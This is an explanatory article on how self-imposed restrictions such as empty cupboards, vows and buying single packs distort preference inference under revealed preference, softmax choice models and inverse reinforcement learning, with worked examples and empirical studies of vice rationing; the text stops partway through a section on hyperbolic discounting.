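# Inferring preferences when people have restricted their own options

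## What does a choice reveal, and how do people restrict their own choices?

Economists, psychologists and engineers who build software that learns from its users often infer what people want from what they do. A shopper who takes an apple and leaves the crisps seems to want the apple more. That inference depends on which options the shopper had, and people often restrict their own options in advance by keeping no crisps in the house, blocking a website during working hours, or walking home by the street without the betting shop. A *menu*, or choice set, is the set of options a person chooses from. A *self-imposed restriction* is an earlier action by that person that removes options from a later menu, makes them harder or more expensive to choose, or rules them out. An observer who sees only the later choice may mistake the restriction for a taste and conclude that someone who never eats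 crisps at home dislikes them. The observer may also miss how much the person values the restriction.

### Revealed preference

Suppose a café sells apples and crisps at the same price, and Ana takes an apple when she could have taken crisps. Economists infer that she considers the apple at least as good as the crisps, as Rubinstein and Salant (2008) explain in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*. They call this *revealed preference*. The encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference* adds economist Paul Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom. If Ana's choice reveals that she strictly prefers the apple, she should not take the crisps on another day when the apple is available. If she does, no single fixed ranking explains both choices.

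The inference holds only if the crisps were available to Ana and the observer knows that they were. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the feasible set, which is everything on offer, from the choice set, which is the options the person actually chooses from. If the two sets are the same, a choice shows that the person ranks the chosen option above everything else on offer. If the choice set holds a single option, the choice reveals nothing about preferences. Otherwise, the choice reflects both the person's preferences and the limits of the choice set, which the observer often cannot see. Sometimes the records are incomplete. For example, a researcher may know which college a student attends but not where the student applied and got in. In other cases, the choice set exists only in the chooser's mind. *Choice Set Misspecification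 in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all she notices. The shop also had a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but it was not in her choice set.

Even when both conditions are met, the ranking that fits a person's behaviour may not be the ranking the person holds in mind. Rubinstein and Salant point out that the standard approach also equates the two. They imagine someone who receives two candidates' files in a pile and always takes the top one without reading either. An observer who thinks of the options as candidates will conclude that this person has an opinion about them.

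### The softmax rule

Real people do not choose the same thing every time, so researchers usually work with probabilities. The commonest model is the *softmax* rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of choosing an option rises with the exponential of its utility, a number that stands for how much the person wants it. For an option $a$ on a menu $M$:

$$P(a \mid M) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_{b \in M} e^{\beta u(b)}}$$

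Here $u$ is utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Let the apple have utility 2 for Ana and the crisps utility 1, and set $\beta$ to 1. The numerator for the apple is $e^2$, about 7.39, and the crisps add $e^1$, about 2.72, to the denominator. Ana therefore takes the apple with probability 7.39/10.11, or about 73 per cent. This rises to about 95 per cent when $\beta$ is 3 and falls to 50 per cent when $\beta$ is 0. Only the gap between the utilities matters, so values of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities as 2 and 1. The denominator sums over only the options on the menu. If the café has run out of crisps, the apple's probability is 7.39/7.39, or 1, and it would still be 1 if Ana strongly disliked apples.

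*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that use such a rule to infer a reward function, a numerical stand-in for preferences, from behaviour. If Ana takes the apple on 73 days out of 100, and the observer assumes the softmax rule with $\beta$ at 1, the apple's utility must exceed that of the crisps by the logarithm of 73/27, which is very nearly 1. With less data, the observer can weigh hypotheses instead. Suppose Ana prefers either apples or crisps by one unit, and the observer thinks both equally likely. After she takes one apple, the probability that she prefers apples rises to 73 per cent, and after a second it rises to 88 per cent. Freedman and colleagues use this Bayesian form, and their formula requires the observer to supply the menu. For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential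 Discounting* (2024) gives the usual extension, in which the exponent includes the value of an action together with the discounted rewards that can follow from it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that several reward functions typically fit the same behaviour, even with the right model. The simplest example is the interchangeable utility pairs, 2 and 1 or 12 and 11.

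### Choices in two stages

The revealed-preference argument and the softmax formula both take the menu as given. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gives an example in which the interesting choice is the menu itself. A traveller who expects to want to watch a film on television tonight will normally make sure the hotel room has a television. Another traveller has the same expectation and for that reason asks for a room without one. Schelling, an economist, remarks that he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

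Each traveller makes a *two-stage choice*, first fixing the menu and then picking from it. The first traveller's evening menu contains the film and a book, while the second traveller's contains only the book. A log of guests' evenings would show the second traveller reading, but the softmax rule gives that probability 1 whatever the traveller thinks of films. The booking reflected what the traveller wanted and was worried about. Most data on behaviour resemble the log rather than the booking. Till receipts list what people bought and browsing histories list the pages they opened, but neither normally includes the decision to stay out of the confectionery aisle or to install a website blocker.

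The stages can be a few hours apart. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, Schelling (1980) reports hearing of a company dining room where staff phoned in their lunch orders at 9.30 and could eat nothing else at noon. They ordered soon after breakfast, when food tempted them least. Someone observing them at noon would see each person with only one option.

Schelling opens that essay with the oldest case in the literature, the passage of the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses learns how to get past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He must plug his crew's ears with wax and have them tie him to the mast, and they must add more rope if he begs for release. *Temptation* is a pull toward an option, felt at the moment of choice, that the person would prefer in advance not to act on. The wax keeps the crew from being tempted, while the ropes leave Ulysses fully exposed to temptation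 but make him unable to act on it.

### How people restrict their own menus

In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the philosopher Jon Elster lists several ways people bind themselves. They remove options, make them more expensive, delay access to them, or keep themselves from knowing that the options exist. People also restrict themselves in a few other ways, and it helps to sort all these methods by what happens to the unwanted option.

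The simplest method is to remove the option. Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, suggests keeping no liquor or sleeping pills in the house, or throwing the car keys into the darkness, where nobody will find them before morning. This deletes the option's term from the denominator of the softmax formula. Removal is rarely complete. The smoker in Schelling's 1980 essay grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal, but three hours later he is out on the street looking for an open shop. He had removed the cigarettes within easy reach but could still get others with more effort.

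A penalty leaves the option on the menu but makes it worse. Schelling's example is a pledge to pay $100 to a political candidate one despises for any cigarette smoked without twenty-four hours' notice. *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (Schelling, 1978) describes a milder version, in which some smokers carry no cigarettes of their own and so face the embarrassment of asking for each one. In both cases the option's term stays in the denominator, but its utility falls. If Ana attached a three-unit penalty to the crisps, their utility would drop from 1 to −2 and she would take the apple about 98 per cent of the time, even though her underlying taste for crisps had not changed.

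People also avoid places. Someone who might accept a first drink, and then a second, can have lunch at a restaurant that serves no alcohol. This is easier than refusing a drink at the table, but the person also gives up everything else on the other restaurant's menu. To an observer, the habit looks like a preference for the chosen restaurant's food. People can use timing in a similar way. Someone who shops for food right after breakfast has the same options but is less hungry when choosing among them.

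A personal rule changes nothing outside the person. Schelling for a time allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal, though cigarettes were just as available in the afternoon. Theorists disagree about whether such a rule removes options or is only another preference about which option to choose. His rule worked well until hard cases arose. He found himself using tortured reasoning on Thanksgiving afternoon and on westward flights across the Atlantic, which prolong the afternoon. He also ate token sandwiches when leaving the ski slopes so that he could smoke on the drive home. He concluded that complete abstinence is easier to enforce than a ration.

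Finally, people cut down their options to save attention. Rubinstein and Salant describe a holidaymaker who first rules out any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another, then thinks carefully about the rest. This shortcut can make the revealed-preference argument fail. Suppose hotel B beats hotel C on stars and price, and that on closer thought the holidaymaker would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. When offered all three, the holidaymaker rules out C because of B and then picks A, but when offered only A and C, they pick C. An observer who sees them choose A from all three will wrongly infer that they prefer A to C.

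The hotel case doesn't involve temptation, and neither do many restrictions that look as if they must. People leave money at home because they fear they will spend it, but also, as Schelling notes, because of thieves on the road, creditors, or friends who want a loan. The wallet is empty in each case, so an observer who learns that a person made a restriction has learned something useful but still has to find out what it was for.

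### Sophisticated and naive agents

People who restrict their options to guard against temptation must forecast what they will want later, which the hotel case does not require. Changing tastes alone don't call for such restrictions. Schelling observes that people want different food at breakfast and at dinner, and ordinarily plan happily for their later wishes. The problem arises when a person expects to want something later and now wants to frustrate that wish.

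In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example in which such a reversal comes from impatience. Asked on 1 February, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April arrives, most people are apt to put the job off. This pattern follows if a person counts today's effort in full and all future effort at 80 per cent. In February, the seven hours count as 5.6 and the eight hours as 6.4, so the person prefers the earlier date. On 1 April, the seven hours count as 7 and the eight hours still count as 6.4, so the person waits.

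O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish two kinds of people who have this preference. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the later change of preference. A *naive* agent does not, and expects in February to do the job on 1 April as planned. Their preferences are identical, but on O'Donoghue and Rabin's account only the sophisticated agent has a reason to want a smaller menu, because the naive agent doesn't expect the change. If both could sign away the later date in February, the sophisticated agent would sign and work seven hours on 1 April, while the naive agent would decline and work eight hours on 15 April. A third person, who weighs all dates equally, would not sign but would also work on 1 April. Someone who has only the work records will therefore group the sophisticated agent with the third person, even though the sophisticated agent shares the naive agent's preferences.

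Whether people restrict their options does not reliably show whether they foresee changes in their own preferences. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), an early economic treatment of the problem, describes two strategies for a person with foresight. One is to commit, either irrevocably or by setting a penalty for one's future self. The other is to drop any plan one would not carry out and choose the best of those that remain, which involves no restriction. Strotz thought commitment would be much more common if people were surer of their future tastes and opportunities; because they are not, they will also pay to keep options open. O'Donoghue and Rabin see elements of both foresight and its absence in how people anticipate their own preferences. The use of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs suggests some foresight, but it is evidently incomplete,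 because so many people predict that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lacked today.

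## What goes wrong when an observer takes the menu as given?

An observer who has only till receipts or a record of how someone spent their evenings must assume a menu, and the easiest assumption is that it included everything the shops sell. When people have restricted their own options, that assumption leads to three errors. The observer may conclude that a person dislikes an option that was in fact missing, overlook how much the person who removed it values its absence, or compare people with different menus as though their tastes had not shaped those menus.

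### Thirty evenings of nuts

Suppose that Ana, who quite liked crisps in the café example, now dislikes them and never buys any. Her neighbour Ben finds crisps tempting. He would rather eat nuts in the evening, but he expects he would open any packet of crisps within reach, so he keeps none at home. Over 30 evenings, both eat nuts every time.

The observer applies the softmax rule with $\beta$ at 1 and assumes that both cupboards held nuts and crisps. Let $g$ be the utility of nuts minus the utility of crisps. The *likelihood* of a gap is the probability it gives to the 30 evenings that the observer saw:

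$$L(g) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}\right)^{30}$$

If the gap is 2, nuts are 88 per cent likely on any one evening, and the probability of nuts on all 30 evenings is 0.88^30, or about 0.02. If the gap is 0, the person is indifferent, nuts are 50 per cent likely each evening, and the probability of 30 in a row is about one in a billion. The observed choices are therefore about 24 million times more likely under a gap of 2 than under indifference. A gap of 5 raises their probability to 0.82, and it keeps rising towards 1 as the gap grows. However strong a dislike of crisps the observer infers, a stronger one would fit the choices better.

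This is roughly right about Ana but badly wrong about Ben. Suppose Ben would prefer crisps to nuts by one unit at the moment of choice, so he would eat crisps on 73 per cent of evenings if he had them. Under the assumed menu, his true gap of −1 has a likelihood of about eight in a billion billion, so the observer almost rules it out.

In fact each cupboard held only nuts, so $L(g)$ equals 1 for every gap. An observer who knows this ends the month with the same beliefs about Ana's and Ben's taste for crisps as at the start.

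Watching for longer does not help. After 60 such evenings, the observer with the wrong menu finds a gap of 2 better supported than indifference by a factor of about 570 trillion, while for the observer with the right menu, the choices still have a likelihood of 1 under every possible preference. Leaving open whether the cupboard held crisps also helps little, because 30 evenings of nuts have a probability of 0.999 if there were crisps and the gap is 10, and a probability of 1 if the cupboard was empty. For the same reason, Barseghyan and colleagues have to assume in their model of hidden menus either that every menu holds at least two options or that they know a limit on how many people face only one.

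### At a friend's house, at the shop and in the cupboard

Ana and Ben behave differently once crisps are within reach. Suppose a friend puts out nuts and crisps, and Ana's gap is 2. She takes nuts with a probability of 88 per cent, and Ben does so with a probability of 27 per cent. If a guest whose tastes the observer doesn't know takes the crisps, the odds that this guest resembles Ben rather than Ana rise about sixfold. One evening at the friend's house is more informative than a year of evenings at home. The evidence is still imperfect, since Ben may have a rule about crisps that he also follows in company, or he may avoid friends who serve them.

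In an ordinary week, their shop receipts both list nuts and no crisps. The difference appears when the offer changes. If the shop gives away a six-bag multipack of crisps with every jar of nuts, Ana may take it to give to a neighbour or forget it at the back of a shelf, while Ben has a reason to hand it back. He may also buy one small bag at full price now and then and eat it on the way home, which Ana has no wish to do.

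If a flatmate stocked the cupboard with crisps, Ana would lose a little shelf space. The effect on Ben depends on a distinction from *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025), which models how people choose what to watch or read online. In the model, each option has a lasting value ("enrichment") and an immediate appeal ("temptation"), and people choose by a weighted average of the two. Suppose that for Ben, nuts have a lasting value of 2 and no immediate appeal, while crisps have no lasting value and an appeal of 4. If he weighs value and appeal equally, nuts score 1 and crisps score 2, which is the one-unit advantage assumed above. Under the softmax rule he eats crisps on 73 per cent of evenings, and the average lasting value of his evenings falls from 2 to 0.54.

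The observer who has inferred a gap of 2 expects the opposite. Demand models usually treat the randomness in softmax choices as day-to-day variation in taste, so an extra option can only help, because the person can take it when it appeals and leave it otherwise. With $\beta$ at 1, the expected gain from adding crisps is $\ln(e^2 + e^0) - 2$, or about 0.13. This is close enough for Ana but has the wrong sign for Ben, and the observer has overlooked why he emptied the cupboard. Even if Ben resisted the crisps every time, resisting might spoil some of his evenings, and the log would still list only nuts.

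Adding crisps could help a different person. Anwar and colleagues include an outside option in their model, which is whatever the person might do instead of choosing from the items on offer. They point out that a moderately tempting item can keep people from something worse. If Ben regularly went out for a takeaway when he had no crisps at home, and regretted it more than he regretted crisps, keeping a packet might be an improvement. His 30 evenings of eating nuts count against that possibility.

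### Tastes sort people into menus

A third neighbour, Carla, enjoys crisps without regret, keeps them in the house and eats them on 10 evenings out of 30. A researcher who wants to know how a stocked cupboard affects people compares her with Ana and Ben, who ate none, and concludes that it leads to ten evenings of crisps a month. By the figures above, a stocked cupboard would lead Ana to eat crisps on about four evenings and Ben on about 22. The estimate is wrong for both because the preferences that affect how often people eat crisps also affect whether they keep them at home. Economists call a menu *endogenous* when it depends on the preferences of the person choosing from it, and there is a body of formal work on what choices can still reveal in that case.

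If the people most at risk keep no crisps at home, the comparison understates how much having crisps there would increase what they eat, but if people stock up because they already plan to eat a lot, it overstates the effect.

A better comparison needs a menu that changed for some reason other than taste. Nakamura and Yao (2020) found one in Japan, where an earthquake shut a tobacco factory and some products disappeared from the market. Smokers who lost at least one option bought as many cigarettes as before, but the tar and nicotine in their monthly purchases fell by about 20 percentage points. Taste still determined which smokers were affected, but not when. The study therefore gives some idea of how removing an option changes behaviour. Because nobody chose this restriction, the study can't measure what a restriction is worth to people who would have chosen it.

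### Shoppers who pay more to buy less

Klaus Wertenbroch, a marketing researcher then at Yale, looked for people like Ben among ordinary shoppers. *Consumption Self-Control by Rationing Purchase Quantities of Virtue and Vice* (Wertenbroch, 1998) starts with regular smokers who buy cigarettes by the pack, although they could easily afford a carton of ten, which costs less per pack. They give up the discount, but with few cigarettes at home, each additional one is more trouble to get.

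To test whether this is deliberate, Wertenbroch matched similar products in pairs, such as regular and light cigarettes. Regular cigarettes are a *relative vice*, and light ones a *relative virtue*, for smokers who prefer regular when they consider only taste and light when they consider only health. Someone who fears they will smoke whatever is in the house has a reason to buy vices in small amounts, so he predicted that vice buyers would respond less to quantity discounts than virtue buyers would.

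Wertenbroch tested the prediction in two laboratory experiments and two studies of real markets. INFORMS's *Profits from Cigarettes, Other "Vice" Products Bolstered by Users Trying to Cut* (1999), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives the main figures. In one experiment, with 304 graduate students, participants gave up quantity discounts to ration vices. In the other, with 310 students, the quantities they preferred depended on how much they needed self-control. A survey of 30 pairs of product categories found that the average discount for doubling a purchase was 25.7 per cent for virtues and 36.4 per cent for vices. That fits the idea that vice buyers need more persuading, though shops set discounts for many reasons. Wertenbroch tried to limit this problem by considering storage costs and frequency of consumption when he chose the categories.

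The last study used over 500,000 data points from a year of sales at a supermarket chain with more than 80 stores in and around Chicago. When prices fell, sales of vices rose less than sales of the matching virtues, in categories that included crisps, beer, ice cream and coffee. The demand curves crossed, so that the vice sold better at high prices and the virtue at low ones. So shoppers did not generally like the vices less; if they had, one would expect the vices to sell less at every price.

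These results are a problem for anyone who estimates demand from store data. Suppose a single bag of crisps costs 50p and a pack of six costs £1.50. Ben buys a single bag. An analyst using a standard model would infer that the other five bags are worth less than £1 to him, or under 20p each. If he comes back the next day and pays 50p for another, the analyst has to attribute this to impatience, forgetfulness or a lack of cupboard space. The analyst will then underestimate how much Ben would eat with six bags at home, and will miss what he pays to avoid having them there.

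The same misreading affects predictions about prices. People who ration their vices look insensitive to price, and Wertenbroch concludes that firms can charge them a premium for small packs. He also conjectures that a higher cigarette tax might backfire by pushing people who buy single packs towards cheaper cartons, a response that a model without self-imposed restrictions would not include.

Another weakness of store totals is that they are the same whether one customer buys a packet twice or two customers buy one each. An observer also cannot use them to tell Ana from Ben. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) mention consumers, whom other researchers call "virtue-lovers", who are not tempted at all by typical indulgences. A multipack offer on crisps may sell poorly because many customers are like that, or because many are rationing themselves. Classifying crisps as a vice does not show which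 explanation is right, since a product can tempt some customers and not others.

### Following individual smokers

Ho's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Self-Control and Overconsumption*, avoids part of this difficulty by tracking individual smokers. It followed 10,607 of them through their card purchases at 121 convenience stores in Maryland from August 2020 to December 2024. Many of the stores offered a discount for buying two packs. Of the smokers, 23.7 per cent never took the offer on their usual brand, while 12.6 per cent always did. After more than half of all single-pack purchases, the smoker bought more cigarettes within two days.

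Some smokers usually passed up the cigarette offers, and indifference to discounts in general does not seem to be the reason. They saved about as much from multi-unit deals on drinks as the other smokers did, 11 cents per transaction against 12. Ho cannot rule out some other motives, such as keeping to a budget for each trip, not wanting to look like a heavy smoker, or habit.

Rationing makes sense only if a second pack leads people to smoke more. Comparing one-pack with two-pack purchases is a poor way to find out, because a smoker may buy two packs on a day when cravings are already strong. In that comparison, the second pack appears to raise daily smoking by 59 per cent. Ho therefore relied on purchases prompted by store discounts, which typically run for weeks or months and do not follow any one smoker's cravings. With these purchases, two packs last 1.48 times as long as one, but they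 would last twice as long if smoking habits did not change. This implies that daily smoking rises by about 35 per cent (2/1.48 ≈ 1.35). A good part of the apparent effect of having a second pack therefore came from the tastes that led people to buy it.

Ho's 35 per cent figure is based on purchases rather than smoking, and people with a spare pack may share it. It also measures the effect only on smokers whom the discount persuaded to buy two packs, so it provides no direct evidence about those who always refuse, who most resemble Ben. To draw conclusions about the whole group, Ho needs a further model, which assumes that smokers want to limit their intake. In that model, 86 per cent are prone to smoke more when they have more. Sophisticated smokers make up 37 per cent of the whole group, naive ones 20 per cent, and those who foresee the problem but underestimate it 29 per cent.

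### Findings that point the other way

Other researchers have found that price cuts sometimes increase sales of vices more than sales of virtues. In *The vices and virtues of consumption choices*, Yan, Tian and colleagues (2017) applied Wertenbroch's model to about 1.5 million purchases by 18,097 British households. They measured *price elasticity*, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by 1 per cent. Wertenbroch's pattern held for baked beans and fruit juice. For example, a 1 per cent price cut went with a 0.35 per cent rise in purchases of regular beans and a 0.87 per cent rise for low-sugar beans. The pattern reversed for crisps and beer. The same price cut went with rises of 1.04 per cent for regular crisps and 0.98 per cent for low-fat crisps, and 1.96 per cent for regular beer and 1.06 per cent for low-alcohol beer. Yan and colleagues also cite Parreño-Selva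 and colleagues (2014), who found that promotions worked better on alcoholic than on non-alcoholic beer. Yan and colleagues suggest that a promotion is itself a temptation, and that people find it hardest to resist when the food is unhealthy.

If that is right, shoppers ration themselves least successfully where they have most reason to. The result for beer is large and hard to dismiss. The result for crisps is weaker, because low-fat crisps made up only about 2 per cent of crisp purchases and the difference is not statistically detectable in convenience stores or among households of the highest social class. The price variable is also a problem, because it is the unit price each household paid, and a household that picks a large pack usually pays less per unit. The estimates may therefore partly reflect the choice of pack rather than a response to price.

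Two other British studies provide less direct evidence. Nakamura, Suhrcke and colleagues (2015), in *Price promotions on healthier compared with less healthy foods*, used the 2010 purchases of 26,986 households. Promotions raised sales by 27.3 per cent in a typical food category and by 35.0 per cent in a category one standard deviation less healthy. This compares whole categories, such as chocolate and vegetables, which also differ in how long they keep. Watt, Beckert and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of price promotions on sales of unhealthy food and drink*, accounted for what households already had at home and estimated that ending simple price cuts would reduce purchases more than ending multi-buy offers in 10 of 12 food and drink groups. Shoppers avoiding large quantities would produce that result, but price cuts were also the more common kind of offer for many of these products,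 which would produce it too.

Yan and colleagues' elasticities for crisps come only from purchases of crisps, so they include no data from Ana or from someone like Ben, who has stopped buying crisps altogether.

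## Is a self-imposed rule a constraint or a preference?

Ben avoided crisps by keeping none at home. Suppose he now shares a flat with someone who always has crisps in the kitchen. He vows not to eat any in the evening, and he still eats nuts every night. If the vow rules out crisps, nuts are his only option and we learn nothing about his preferences from his choice. If crisps are still an option, he seems to prefer nuts. Diets, budgets and table manners raise the same problem, because they can shape people's choices for years without physically removing any options.

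### The garden chair and the last mango

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, describes a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair but won't hurry over to claim it herself. Another person prefers mangoes to apples but refuses to take the last mango from the basket, though she is pleased if someone presses it on her.

A ranking of who sits where, or who eats what, cannot explain this behaviour, because the guest ends up in the same chair whether she takes it or the host gives it to her. Sen, an economist, calls the end result the *culmination outcome*. The *comprehensive outcome* also includes how the result came about and who did the choosing. The guest might rank being given the good chair first, sitting on a hard one second and grabbing the good one last. When nobody assigns her a seat, she takes a hard chair because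 it is the better of the two outcomes open to her. An observer who records only where she sits will wrongly conclude that she likes hard chairs.

Sen also considers a way to keep the rule out of the ranking. In his description, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, the person first narrows the menu $S$ to a "permissible" subset $K(S)$, then looks for a maximal option within that subset. An option is *maximal* if no other option is strictly better. Sen prefers "maximal" to "best" partly because people often have to choose before they have finished making up their minds. If someone cannot compare nuts with an apple, and no other snack is better than either, both are maximal but neither is best.

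### One set of choices, two explanations

Suppose Ben's kitchen has crisps, nuts and apples, and in the evening he prefers crisps to nuts and nuts to apples. Because of his vow, he takes nuts whenever there are any, and an apple when the nuts have run out.

If the vow is a constraint, Ben rules out crisps and chooses from the rest according to his tastes. If it is part of his preferences, he considers every option and ranks nuts first, apples second and breaking his vow last. Both explanations predict all four choices. The choices also don't show where crisps rank in his tastes, because under the vow he would make the same choices whether crisps were his favourite snack or his least favourite.

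This holds well beyond Ben's kitchen. Take any finite menu $S$, any rule that permits at least one option on it, and any ranking $R$ with no cycles of strict preference. The ranking may be incomplete. Then there is a ranking $R_S$ of the whole menu that gives the same choices as the rule and $R$ together:

$$M(S, R_S) = M(K(S), R)$$

Here $M$ stands for the maximal options. $R_S$ ranks the permitted options as in the original ranking and places every forbidden option below all of them. A forbidden option can never be maximal, because at least one permitted option beats it. A permitted option loses only to the permitted options that beat it before. Sen calls such a ranking an "as if" preference because it matches the person's behaviour without describing how the person thinks.

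The subscript in $R_S$ matters because the ranking may have to change from one menu to another. Ben's vow forbids the same food every time, so one ranking covers all his menus. For rules of manners, one ranking may not be enough. Bossert and Suzumura discuss an example that Sen published in 1993, in which a diner takes nothing when the basket holds one apple but takes an apple when it holds two. She chooses nothing over that apple in one case and the apple over nothing in the other, which violates the weak axiom, so no fixed ranking of the options, as listed, explains her choices. The violation does not show whether she is obeying a constraint or has a preference that depends on the menu.

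### Which observations help?

A constraint removes an option, while a preference against it can be outweighed. One way to tell them apart is to wait for a lapse. Suppose Ben would like crisps more than nuts by one unit of utility, as before, and his vow works like a five-unit penalty on eating crisps. Under the softmax rule with $\beta$ at 1, he eats crisps on 1.8 per cent of evenings. He then has a 58 per cent chance of getting through 30 evenings without a lapse, so a clean month is weak evidence for a constraint. A clean year would have a probability of only about 0.1 per cent, but a strong enough preference against crisps fits any clean record almost as well as a constraint, as with the empty cupboard.

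A lapse is more informative, but only if it actually breaks the vow. If Ben eats crisps on his birthday, he may have broken his vow, or the vow may have always allowed for birthdays. Similarly, if he accepts £20 to eat crisps, either he is willing to break the vow for that amount or the vow never covered eating them for money.

It also helps to know when a rule starts and stops. If someone eats crisps until Lent, gives them up for Lent and goes back to them at Easter, a rule is a better explanation than two changes of taste that happened to fall on those dates. With an open-ended vow like Ben's, the observer may have to wait years to see what Ben eats without it, and by then Ben may no longer like crisps.

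People sometimes also take steps to escape their own rules. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, describe experiments by Kivetz and Simonson, who offered people a choice of prizes in real and hypothetical lotteries. About 25 per cent chose a treat, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash of equal or greater value. When the alternative was credit towards grocery bills, 92 per cent took the cash. Those who chose the treat explained that they would have spent the cash on something like the rent. Someone who saw only their ordinary spending might conclude that they had little interest in such treats.

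Statistical models can recover more about a rule if they restrict how it may affect choices. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023) models selfish people who deliberately randomise when their choices affect others. It assumes that the menu influences this randomness only through its most normative option, roughly the one that the person's own standards favour most. The higher that option ranks by those standards, the less the choice probabilities respond to differences in payoff. Adding a very generous option can therefore push the odds between two other options closer to even, although hardly anyone takes it, whereas in the softmax model a third option never changes those odds. Under these assumptions, choices reveal how a person ranks options under the norm, but not how far apart the options are. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, because the more general model behind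 this one lets the menu affect randomness in any way.

### Writing the rule down

Bossert and Suzumura keep the rule separate from the preferences. They represent it as a list of pairs, each containing a menu and an option the person may not take from it. The diner's list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple when the only alternative is nothing. The list can be any length, provided it leaves at least one permitted option on every menu.

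If a self-imposed rule is a constraint, it changes what a choice reveals. Choosing $x$ shows that $x$ is at least as good as $y$ only if the rule permitted $y$ on that menu. For example, a diner may have a rule against taking the last apple. Leaving it then reveals nothing about whether she likes apples, so it doesn't conflict with her taking one when there are two, which shows that she likes having an apple at least as much as going without.

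Behaviour is *norm-conditionally rationalizable* if a single preference relation explains it once the observer sets aside the forbidden options. Bossert and Suzumura prove that such a relation exists exactly when the options a person chooses from a menu always include any permitted option on it that has been revealed to be at least as good as every permitted option there. For the relation to be a complete and transitive ranking, this must also hold for preferences inferred through chains, such as nuts over toast when the person chose nuts over apples on one menu and apples over toast on another.

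This condition can fail. Suppose Ben takes nuts when all three snacks are there but always takes an apple when the crisps have run out. His vow permits both nuts and apples on both menus, so his first choice reveals that nuts are at least as good as apples. Nuts should then be among his choices from the second menu, but they aren't, so no preference relation combined with this vow can explain what he does.

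The approach also covers protest. In another of Sen's examples, which Gaertner and Xu later formalised and Bossert and Suzumura mention, a government bans every newspaper except its own. A reader who might have chosen the government paper when the others were available now refuses to buy it. If her rule forbids buying the paper when it is the only one on sale, we can't infer from her refusal how she would rank it against the banned papers.

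However, the observer has to know the rule in advance. Someone who writes the list after seeing the choices could forbid everything the person did not take, and a preference relation that treats all options as equally good would then explain any behaviour. The observer can learn the rules of table manners by asking other people, but a private vow like Ben's is much harder to establish unless he has told someone or written it down.

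### Would a better description solve the problem?

Defenders of the weak axiom have a simpler answer to the apple example, which is that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different acts and so should count as different options. Described this way, the diner's choices are consistent. She prefers going without to taking the last apple, and prefers taking one of two apples to going without.

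Sometimes this is plainly right. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance but stays at home if the host is also offering cocaine. As Bossert and Suzumura explain, the guest learns from the extra offer what kind of house it is. Tea in a house where people use cocaine is a different outcome from tea in a house that seems free of it, and the guest can rank staying at home between the two. The diner, however, learns nothing about the first apple from the second, which matters only because of the rule.

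Redescribing the options can make any behaviour look consistent. Crisps, nuts and apples can form four menus of at least two options, and a person who picks one option from each can produce 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 patterns. A fixed ranking without ties allows only six of them, so the other 18 would prove it wrong. But if the description of each option may include everything else on the menu, "nuts with crisps available" and "nuts without crisps available" become different options. No option then appears on more than one menu, so all 24 patterns fit some ranking. Revealed preference then only records Ben's choices, and an observer who learns what he takes from one menu can no longer predict what he will take from another.

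A more limited redescription avoids this. The observer can decide beforehand which features count and include only those that someone could check without knowing the person's rule, such as how many apples are left or which slice of cake is largest. The hypothesis that a guest likes bigger slices but always leaves the largest predicts one particular slice from every plate, so a single choice can refute it. An observer who knew nothing about Ben's tastes, and allowed that he might always take his favourite snack or always take his second favourite, could still fit only 12 of the 24 patterns.

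The features have to match the rule, though. Bossert and Suzumura criticise Baigent and Gaertner's earlier theory, in which a polite person passes over any option they prefer to all the others. If the bowl holds one apple and one orange, good manners don't require someone who prefers apples to take the orange, because everyone else may want the orange.

Redescription also doesn't show what Ben would eat if he gave up his vow. Putting "eating crisps in breach of a vow" at the bottom of his ranking can explain every evening so far, but his choice without the vow would depend on how much he likes crisps. So the limited version keeps revealed preference testable, but anyone who wants to predict Ben's behaviour under a different rule still has to separate the rule from his taste for crisps.

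### Rules that depend on precedent

Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, distinguishes two ways people resist temptation, either of which could explain why Ben keeps his vow when the crisps are in front of him. In *suppression*, people keep their attention off the tempting option or avoid reconsidering it. In *resolve*, they treat the present choice as a test case for many future ones. Suppression is closer to a constraint, since the person tries not to weigh the option at all. A person using resolve does weigh it, but takes those future choices into account as well as that evening's snack.

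Ainslie, a psychiatrist, bases his account of resolve on *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's value falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. A reward worth $A$ after a delay of $D$ days has a present value of $A/(1+kD)$, where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose $k$ is 1, and Ben can either eat crisps tonight for 6 units of immediate pleasure or abstain for 10 units of benefit tomorrow. Tomorrow's benefit is worth 5 units to him tonight, so if he considers only tonight's choice, he eats the crisps.

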